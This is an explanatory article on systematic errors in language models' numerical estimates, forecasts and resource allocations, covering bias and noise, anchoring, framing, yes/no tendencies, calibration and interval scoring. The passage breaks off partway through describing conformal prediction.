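# Systematic errors of large language models in estimating quantities and allocating resources

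## What counts as a systematic error in a judgement

A large language model is a computer program built on a neural network. Developers train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. People ask them what a project will cost, what a cleaner river is worth, or which of forty grant applications deserves the money. Some of these questions require an estimate, which is a number for a quantity that isn't readily known, and others require an allocation, which is a decision about how to divide a limited resource among competing uses or people.

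A systematic error, or bias, is a departure from a stated standard that recurs in the same direction. Random error, by contrast, makes answers to the same question too low on some occasions and too high on others. Bias in this sense includes prejudice against a group but is not limited to it. Showing a bias requires repeated answers and a standard to compare them with, and the standard is usually harder to supply.

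### How a model arrives at a number

A language model generates numbers the same way it generates other text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software draws one according to those probabilities. If "120" has a 60% chance and "150" a 40% chance, asking the same question repeatedly will eventually produce both answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

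In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero, although in theory they shouldn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Once the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts matched.

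Many reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, don't offer a temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for such models, while DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it. This may not matter much. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) ran ten models five times each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one that applied temperature zero, was no more consistent across runs than the other nine.

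Still, the error often has a source other than random sampling. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to each model 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed, and all 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of the question-and-model pairs. The exceptions were concentrated in particular models and question formats. GPT-5 mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points on open questions and the last-listed by 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice on nearly half of the decisive pairs when the two options swapped places, while order had little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra's choices. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), choices became more concentrated on the early options as the list grew.

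Wording also affects models' judgements, though less for better models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) used models as judges and added informal fillers to the text they judged. A Llama model reversed about 12% of its decisions, and a GPT model reversed about 2%.

The form of answer requested can also change a model's estimate. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked models for the most a household should pay for cleaner water. When the models could reason before naming a figure, instead of replying with only a dollar amount, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, requested several candidate estimates at once, with or without a weight for each. On probability problems with a calculable answer, asking for weights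 raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain mean to average the same candidates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came mainly from changes in the candidates themselves.

Researchers can even get two answers from one reply. Some take a model's choice from the probabilities of the first token, without reading the finished text. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper, cites work from 2024 in which the first-token choice and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time. "The model's estimate" therefore means what a model produced under one wording, one order and one allowance for reasoning. A test that varies none of these measures the model and those conditions together.

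### Bias and noise

Suppose the true value is 100 and a model, asked three times, answers 118, 120 and 122. The errors are 18, 20 and 22. Squaring them and taking the mean gives the mean squared error, a standard measure of how far off a set of answers is:

(18² + 20² + 22²) / 3 = 402.67

Each error has two parts: the distance from that answer to the average answer (−2, 0 and 2), and the distance from the average answer to the truth (20 every time). When one squares the sum of the two parts and averages, the cross terms cancel, because distances from an average always add up to zero. What remains is

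mean squared error = bias² + variance = 20² + 2.67 = 402.67

The variance is the noise, the variation between answers that has no consistent direction. Averaging N independent answers divides the variance by N but does not change the bias. The expected squared error of the average is 400.89 with three answers and 400.09 with thirty. It never falls below 400, because adding answers only tends to bring the average closer to 120.

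A source that answers 80, 100 and 120 looks far less dependable, but its mean squared error is only 266.67, all of it noise, and averaging thirty such answers reduces the expected squared error to 8.89. A user who reran a question and saw 118, 120 and 122 would probably be reassured by the agreement, but shouldn't be. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, a study of models whose categories and rankings shifted between identical runs, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) warn that a system "can repeat the same wrong answer".

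Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error persists when it answers the same question repeatedly. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of things nobody can look up, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models and split each error into the part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and the part specific to one answer. The shared part made up a median 90.6% of the variance in error. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% reduction expected if the answers had been unbiased on each question. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), attributed about 87% of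 squared error to bias on individual questions, in ten models that mostly had to answer before explaining.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. The largest has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The answers of a leading model may well share less error with one another. Asking a different model doesn't fully avoid shared error either. In the larger study, two models' errors on the same questions had correlations of 0.60–0.69, even after the researchers removed the tendency of all 15 models to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

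A model can be biased on individual questions without being biased on average, for example if it overestimates one city's population by 20% and underestimates another's by 20%. Qwen3-8B came close to this on the Fermi questions. Its mean error was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but repeated sampling barely improved its accuracy on any single question. A mean error near zero is little help to someone with only one question to ask. An error becomes predictable, and worth naming, when it goes in the same direction across many questions.

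Whether an error is bias or noise can also depend on how people use the model. If a buyer always lists the incumbent supplier first, the model's preference for the first option is a bias towards the incumbent. If the buyer shuffles the list each time, the same preference becomes noise, which averaging over several orderings will remove.

### Standards for judging an answer

The calculations above needed the figure of 100, but most questions about what something is worth or what someone deserves have no such figure. For those questions, whether a critic can fairly call a judgement an error depends on what the critic uses instead.

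A known fact is the best standard because it shows both the size and the direction of an error. Reference answers still need checking, though. On 144 of the 529 Fermi questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the models' median answer was more than three orders of magnitude from the reference value, and some references were absurd; one gave a person around 10⁹⁰ ancestors. A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen, so only a long run of such forecasts can show a bias.

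An answer can sometimes be judged without knowing the real-world fact, because the terms of the problem determine the best answer. In one of Jhang's test problems, 1% of the population has a condition (the base rate), and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of people without the condition. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the condition test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 without it. The chance that someone who tests positive has the condition is therefore 90 in 1,080, or 8.33%. A model that answers 90% is wrong about the problem as written, whether or not the problem describes any real clinic.

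Even when there is no fact or calculation to check answers against, they can still contradict each other. If a model values cleaning up one river at $500 and cleaning up that river plus another at $300, at least one figure must be wrong, assuming the second clean-up does no harm, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Economists who value unpriced goods have many such tests, and Alexander and Kling caution that passing them shows that the answers are coherent, not that they are correct. For example, a model that doubled every valuation would still pass the river test.

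An organisation can also set the standard by adopting a rule. A hospital that treats patients in order of urgency can count it as an error when a model moves a less urgent patient up the list for being younger, though a hospital whose policy favours the young might consider the same list correct. Such an error shows that the model didn't follow the rule, but not whether the rule is good. Similarly, a claim that a model divides things "unfairly" means little until someone specifies the rule of fairness.

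Researchers very often compare models' answers with people's decisions, but on its own this is the weakest standard. Alexander and Kling call it "a weak substitute" for accuracy, because human answers are themselves uncertain and a model could reason well without reproducing them. People also have biases, so a model that closely matches them may have learned their mistakes as well as their skills. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave prominent model families experiments designed by psychologists and economists to expose human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions of preference, but the advanced large models frequently gave the rational answer to questions of belief. A score based on resemblance to people would rate the first result above the second.

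Human decisions are a proper standard when there is a separate reason to rely on them, such as a record of outcomes showing that the people were right, or a policy of following their judgement. Without such a reason, a comparison shows only that the model and those particular people differ, not who is mistaken. The difference still matters to anyone about to replace one with the other.

### Budgets and opportunity cost

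Allocation adds a complication, because an option's worth depends on what else the resource could be used for. For example, a school might have $3,000 to spend on tutoring and reading glasses. The figures are the number of extra pupils that each successive $1,000 helps.

| | Tutoring | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Second $1,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Third $1,000 | 2 | 4 |

The $3,000 limit is the budget constraint. Each figure in the table is a marginal value, the gain from the next $1,000. The opportunity cost of spending that $1,000 is the value of the best alternative given up. Because the gains shrink as spending rises, the school does best by giving each $1,000 in turn to whichever programme would help more pupils with it. It funds tutoring (10 pupils), then glasses (8), then tutoring again (6), which helps 24 pupils in total. The last $1,000 has an opportunity cost of 5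 pupils, the number a second round of glasses would have helped.

If a model is asked which programme is better, "tutoring" is a sound reply, since the full $3,000 would help 18 pupils if spent on tutoring and 17 if spent on glasses. But a school that took this reply as advice to fund only tutoring would help six fewer pupils than it could have. The estimates were correct, but the question left out the alternative use of the money.

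Biased estimates spoil the division of a fixed budget only if the bias falls unevenly across the options. If a model overstates every figure in the table by 20%, the order of the steps and the division stay the same, though the inflated totals might lead the school to spend money it should have kept. If it overstates only the glasses figures, by 25%, the second $1,000 spent on glasses appears to help 6.25 pupils, more than tutoring's 6, and the school ends up helping 23 pupils.

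*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) includes a test in which the scarce resource is measurements rather than money. After seven rounds of results, models had four measurements to use in searching for the best candidate. In one version the readings were exact, so measuring an old candidate again could reveal nothing and used up a measurement that could have gone to a new one. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 still used between about a quarter and more than half of these measurements on repeats. When readings are noisy, some repetition makes sense, and it takes a calculation to decide how much is too much.

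### Answers that software can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), AI has helped solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

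Models from the same months make errors in much simpler judgements. In a September result, Claude Sonnet 5's judgements depended on the order of two options. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended ones. Its evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers rejected papers written by leading agents, so applying the point to estimates and allocations is an extrapolation, though a natural one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) raises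 the possibility that mathematical skill doesn't transfer far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, but adds that nobody knows.

Part of the gap may come from how bias and noise affect repeated answers. When software can check an answer, noise is useful because a model can make a thousand attempts and needs only one good one. On the Fermi questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a single answer fell within one order of magnitude of the reference 31.6% of the time. Among thirty answers, at least one did so on 57.3% of the questions. But nothing in the answers showed which one was good, and the average of all thirty fell within that range on only 33.4% of the questions.

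## Experiments borrowed from the psychology of human judgement

Psychologists can detect errors in judgement without knowing the correct answer by asking the same question in two versions that differ only in something irrelevant. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so the gap shows an error whatever the true figure is.

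Researchers test language models in the same way. They write a control version and a treatment version, put each to the model many times, and compare the average answers. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, had models choose from a numbered scale and scored the shift as

s = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction people's answers usually do. If a model's average choice on an 11-point scale rises from 5 to 7 after it sees a high number, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. A score of zero means the irrelevant feature made no difference on average. The score doesn't show which of the two answers is better.

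Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one such as the result of spinning a wheel. A framing effect is a change in people's answers when the same facts are described differently. Most people prefer a policy that saves 200 of 600 lives to one that lets 400 of the 600 die, though the two are identical. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of things to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and many rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

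Base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is, needs a different test, because the base rate is relevant and the error is an answer that fails to move. Take Jhang's medical problem, in which 1% of people have the disease and the test detects 90% of cases, and lower the rate of false alarms from 10% to 9%. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is then

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

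If 10% of people have the disease, the same calculation gives 0.090 / 0.171, or about 53%. Someone who answers 90% both times has considered only the test, while someone who answers 1% and then 10% has ignored it.

### Beliefs and preferences

To compare beliefs and preferences, Bini and colleagues asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families sixteen published questions, 100 times each. These models came out between 2022 and 2024 (the four most capable in 2023 and 2024), so the results apply to systems several generations old.

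Ten of the questions concern beliefs. Three of these test whether the model allows for sample size. The others cover base rates, conjunctions, the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails to be more likely after a run of heads), the search for confirming evidence, anchoring, and two kinds of overconfidence. The six preference questions concern risk and time. Three come from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The rest test whether the model considers gambles one at a time instead of together, avoids unknown odds, and gives extra weight to immediate rewards.

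In the first version of one preference question, the model has $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second version, it has $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both versions in all 100.

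The table counts the questions on which a clear majority of a model's replies were rational, or matched the usual human error.

| Model | Rational on beliefs (of 10) | Human-like on preferences (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Smaller and older models were generally less rational on belief questions and less human-like on preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for instance, was rational on only two belief questions, and Claude 2 was human-like on only one preference question.

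Repeating each question 100 times added little information, because most models gave the same kind of answer to a given question every time, and nearly every bias was tested with a single question. On base rates, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B were always right and Claude 3 Opus never was, though 90 of its 100 answers didn't match the human error either. A different base-rate question might have reversed that result. Bini and colleagues also define rational preferences narrowly. They count only choosing the certain sum in both versions of the $1,500 question as rational, though gambling in both is just as consistent.

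Their forecasting task suggests that the models' good record on beliefs has limits. Models were given a chart of 40 past values of a random series and predicted later ones. When predicting one step ahead, the large models estimated about correctly how much a high or low value tends to persist, while the smaller ones overestimated it, as people do. When predicting five steps ahead, the large models overestimated it too.

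Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers across the twelve models by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs. Telling it to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points. But when Bini and colleagues added a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers to the three prospect-theory questions fell by about 29 points.

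### Eight biases in one average

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested many more models, 45 in all, on new questions. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, used software to produce variants with different details, and collected more than 2.8 million replies. The models ranged from a Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

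The low end of that range is o4-mini's average over all eight biases, and the high end is the smallest Qwen2.5's. Rates on individual biases vary much more, so these averages are of little use in choosing a model for one kind of decision. Gemma 2 9B gave the biased answer to 1% of the questions on confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and 84% of those on framing. On framing alone, the rate ran from 6% for o4-mini to 87% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. GPT-4.1 had the second-best average but gave the biased answer to 47% of the questions on representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype).

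The percentages also don't measure a shift, because Knipper and colleagues label each reply as biased, unbiased or unrelated without a control version to compare it with. In one of their framing examples, the user chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, so choosing the second counts as biased. A model that picked at random would be labelled biased half the time, so the weakest models' scores may reflect guessing as much as consistent bias.

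Some of the labels are also debatable. One example offers a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count choosing the certain 100 as biased. Under expected utility theory, the standard that Bini and colleagues used, a cautious person can reasonably take the 100.

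### Inaction and the answer "no"

A preference for doing nothing is hard to call an error on its own, because respectable moral views support it. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) therefore compared models with people and checked whether the models contradicted themselves.

The first of their four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction in the dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. In the conflicts between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. However, according to an interview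 with Cheung by the news site 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act, and the models matched them only when it did.

The second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent rewordings to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". If one version asks whether to report an employer's wrongdoing and the other asks whether to keep quiet about it, a respondent who favours inaction will answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, while one who favours the word "no" will answer "no" to both. The models showed both tendencies, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report that Cheung and colleagues found a framing shift of 45% for the models and 5% for people. The third study used everyday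 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and both tendencies appeared again in the models but not in the human participants.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only the initial training on text, one was also fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong preferences for inaction and for "no". Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, these preferences probably came from what the chatbot training rewarded rather than from fine-tuning itself, though the evidence covers only one family of models. Dolan quotes Maier's conclusion that people's ratings of replies, a common basis for chatbot training, are not enough to detect these biases.

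Other researchers have confirmed that the form of a question affects a model's answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a tendency to agree but found that models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements don't hold.

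Newer models don't all lean towards "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, under a total of 23 settings. Huang varied the wording, the printed order and the labels independently to separate three tendencies that an ordinary yes-or-no question mixes together: favouring a particular word, favouring a place in the list, and affirming whatever the question proposes. Each tendency is scored from −1 to 1, and either extreme is the strongest possible pull.

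With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the ordinary test. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards the last-printed option. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, scored −0.08 but had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming. Such a model tends to agree both that it approves of an act and, when the question is reversed, that it opposes the act. Swapping "yes" and "no" on the page can't reveal this tendency. Claude Sonnet 5 had it too, and also leaned towards the word "yes".

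All 23 settings showed at least one of these effects, although the effects were all small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. The models' underlying judgements were still fairly stable. Huang also collected their decisions as free text, which a second model classified, and these agreed well with the models' ratings on a graded scale (median correlation 0.87).

### Frames and anchors in practical tasks

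In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), Wang and Redelmeier asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for recommendations on clinical cases built around ten biases. They compared the replies with strict rules of rationality and with earlier results from clinicians, and found significant discrepancies for most of the biases. In a lung cancer case, 75% of replies favoured surgery when the statistics gave the chance of survival, and fewer did when the statistics gave the chance of death.

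A doctor who asked either model for advice would therefore have influenced the answer by choosing which statistic to give. But the prompts told the models to answer as invented clinicians, and a model that imitates a doctor may imitate a doctor's mistakes. The study can't show how much of the framing effect would remain without that role. In Bini and colleagues' experiments, the retail-investor instruction had a modest effect of this kind.

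A high opening offer can act as an anchor and raise the price a model agrees to pay. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain with each other over 161 products from online classified advertisements. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. The buyer then did significantly worse with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. They agreed on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750. Yet in 32 of 50 GPT-4o negotiations that the researchers read closely, the buyer expressed more satisfaction after the high opening offer than without it.

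Warning the buyer about the tactic recovered part of the loss. Results for reasoning models were mixed. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 did, but o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o unless it had the warning. Unlike the number on a spun wheel, an opening price gives the buyer some information about what the seller will accept. Moving an offer toward it can therefore be sensible, so not all of the buyer's loss is a bias.

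Kapetanovic and colleagues used an anchor that carried no information. Companies increasingly use models to mark text written by other models, and a text that fails may be resubmitted with its old score attached. The researchers had eight models mark 20 texts of moderate to good quality out of 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark.

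Seven of the eight models gave lower marks on average when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points. Llama 3.1 8B's average barely changed. It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the strict sense, which should make an earlier score of 1 lower the marks more than an earlier score of 3.9. When GPT-4.1 marked a summary, lower earlier scores did produce lower marks. But when it marked a piece of creative writing, its average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 and the size of the earlier score made almost no difference, so it may have been responding to the information that the text had failed before.

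In a second test, Kapetanovic and colleagues used marketing messages that people had already checked for compliance with the rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it couldn't see the older model's label and 11.3% when it could, so seeing the first result made the second check much less effective.

### Famous questions and reasonable answers

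Many of these experiments appear in textbooks, and models train on textbooks. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, includes the anchoring question about African countries from the 1974 experiment. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases, and Gemma 4 31B in 99.32%. A model that can recall the answer doesn't need to estimate it, so its resistance to the anchor doesn't predict how it will handle an unfamiliar quantity. Bini and colleagues took their anchoring question from the same experiment, which makes the perfect scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on it less impressive.

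Memorisation might explain part of the contrast Bini and colleagues report between beliefs and preferences. Textbooks usually give and explain the correct answer to the Linda problem, but for choices between gambles they mostly report what people choose. A model that had absorbed both would appear rational in its beliefs and human-like in its preferences. Bini and colleagues conjecture instead that larger training sets improve beliefs while training on human feedback makes preferences more human, but their data can't distinguish this explanation from memorisation.

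Researchers can write new questions so that models can't simply recall answers to famous ones. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, and Knipper and colleagues wrote their own scenarios. Knipper and colleagues still found bias-consistent answers in nearly all the models they tested, so recall of famous questions can't explain all such answers.

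A harder objection to answer is that a human-like reply may be reasonable. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B was asked who was more likely to be a photographer, Benjamin, in a baggy designer shirt and tattoos, or James, in formal clothes. Its answer was Benjamin, and included a note that there was no definitive link between clothes and profession. The researchers count only "It could be either" as unbiased. But the question asked who was more likely, and clothes are evidence about jobs, though weak. Similarly, a patient might reasonably infer that a surgeon who chooses to quote the survival rate is confident.

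*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* develops this objection. It argues that mental shortcuts serve people well in many circumstances, and proposes assessing how well a bias works in practice before trying to remove it. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring and reducing these effects in models, says psychologists are still debating the issue. Both sides accept that shortcuts cause systematic departures from the formal rules in laboratory tests, but they disagree about whether to call those departures mistakes.

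The objection has some force against the marking study, because the models weren't told that the earlier scores were random, and a genuine earlier score would be worth considering. Jhang tests this distinction by presenting the same number as either randomly generated or from a reliable source. The objection has little force against the yes-or-no results, because approving of an act and opposing it are contradictory on any sensible reading of the two questions.

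### Results from newer models

Kraishan's study, from October 2026, drew 30 workplace scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, answered them in 12,350 calls. Anchoring was the only bias that affected the models in the same direction as people. Framing reliably had the opposite effect, so a description that draws people towards an option pushed the models away from it. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent) and confirmation bias also tended to be reversed in all seven models, but five scenarios per bias are too few to be sure. These reversed effects are still biases, because irrelevant wording changes the answer, and a correction designed for human errors could make them worse.

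Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it generated more reasoning text. However, GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, so Kraishan could not test the effect of much longer reasoning.

The classic effects also vary widely between recent models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human effects and Gemma 4 31B only 5. Anchoring is the most persistent of these effects, but studies disagree about whether more capable models anchor less. Jhang cites a 2025 comparison of 11 models in which the larger and reasoning models anchored less, and a 2026 study in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor.

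## Numerical estimates and forecasts checked against the truth

Asking a model two versions of a question can show that irrelevant wording changes its answer, but not how far either answer is from the truth. Measuring that error requires questions with known answers, such as the final cost of a finished job or the outcome of an event that has since happened. It also requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns an answer and the truth into a number. The rule depends on whether the answer is a single figure, a range or a probability.

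### Scoring a figure, a range and a probability

Researchers usually score a single figure, or point estimate, by its error, which is the estimate minus the true value. A positive error means the estimate was too high, and a negative error means it was too low. Mean squared error gives large misses more weight. For quantities of very different sizes, researchers often compare logarithms instead, so that an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low are both off by one power of ten.

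A range comes with a stated level, as in "90% sure that it will cost between $100 and $200". One such range can't show whether the 90% was justified, but out of a hundred of them about ninety should contain the truth. The share that do is the coverage. Coverage alone is easy to game, since a forecaster could give absurdly wide ranges on nine questions and a hopelessly narrow one on the tenth. The Winkler interval score therefore penalises width as well as misses. For a range from L to U,

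score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range)

where α is the share of cases that should fall outside, or 0.10 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. If the range is 100 to 200 and the true value is 260, the score is 100 + 20 × 60 = 1,300. A range of 100 to 300 would have scored only 200. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 point, and it saves 20 points if the truth lies above, so the change pays as long as the chance of that exceeds 5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves 5% on each side.

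The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, someone who always says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who always says 90% will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Answering 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster gains nothing from knowing which outcome is more likely.

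Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

### Ranges that barely widen

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested the ranges that models give for their estimates. Their question set, FermiEval, comes from Science Olympiad, a school science competition, and each answer is a power of ten. For instance, covering Pennsylvania in pennies takes about 10¹³ pennies. The researchers used 500 questions for fitting corrections and 500 for testing. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap models even in October 2025. Each model could reason briefly, then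 had to finish with two whole numbers, the exponents at the bottom and top of its range. The prompts asked for ranges at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence levels.

The 99% ranges contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly changed the coverage, as GPT-4o mini's results show. The last column comes from a second method, in which Epstein and colleagues asked the model for a single integer and read off the probability it assigned to each possible integer. They then collected the most likely integers until their combined probability reached the required level.

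| Level | Coverage of the ranges the model wrote | Coverage of ranges built from its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's probabilities therefore reflected much of the uncertainty missing from the ranges it wrote. Bad reference answers can't account for most of the shortfall, because the second method's ranges, from the same model, contained 90% of the same answers. The references are still rough estimates, and a bad one can make a good range count as a miss.

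Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call a perception tunnel. They suggest that a model has inferred a probability distribution over possible answers, but on each query uses only one random slice of it, containing a fixed share β of the probability, as if it were the whole. A 99% range then covers 99% of the slice, or 0.99 × β of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, coverage should be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels in the table, roughly what GPT-4o mini achieved.

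If they are right, asking for the range many times and combining the extreme ends would recover the full spread. But this would not help when the whole spread is too high or too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a model's repeated answers to a Fermi question shared most of their error, which suggests that this problem is common.

The correction they tested, called conformal prediction, doesn't depend on the explanation. It works in four steps.

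1. Collect the model's ranges for n questions with known answers, all at the same level.
2. For each question, record how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
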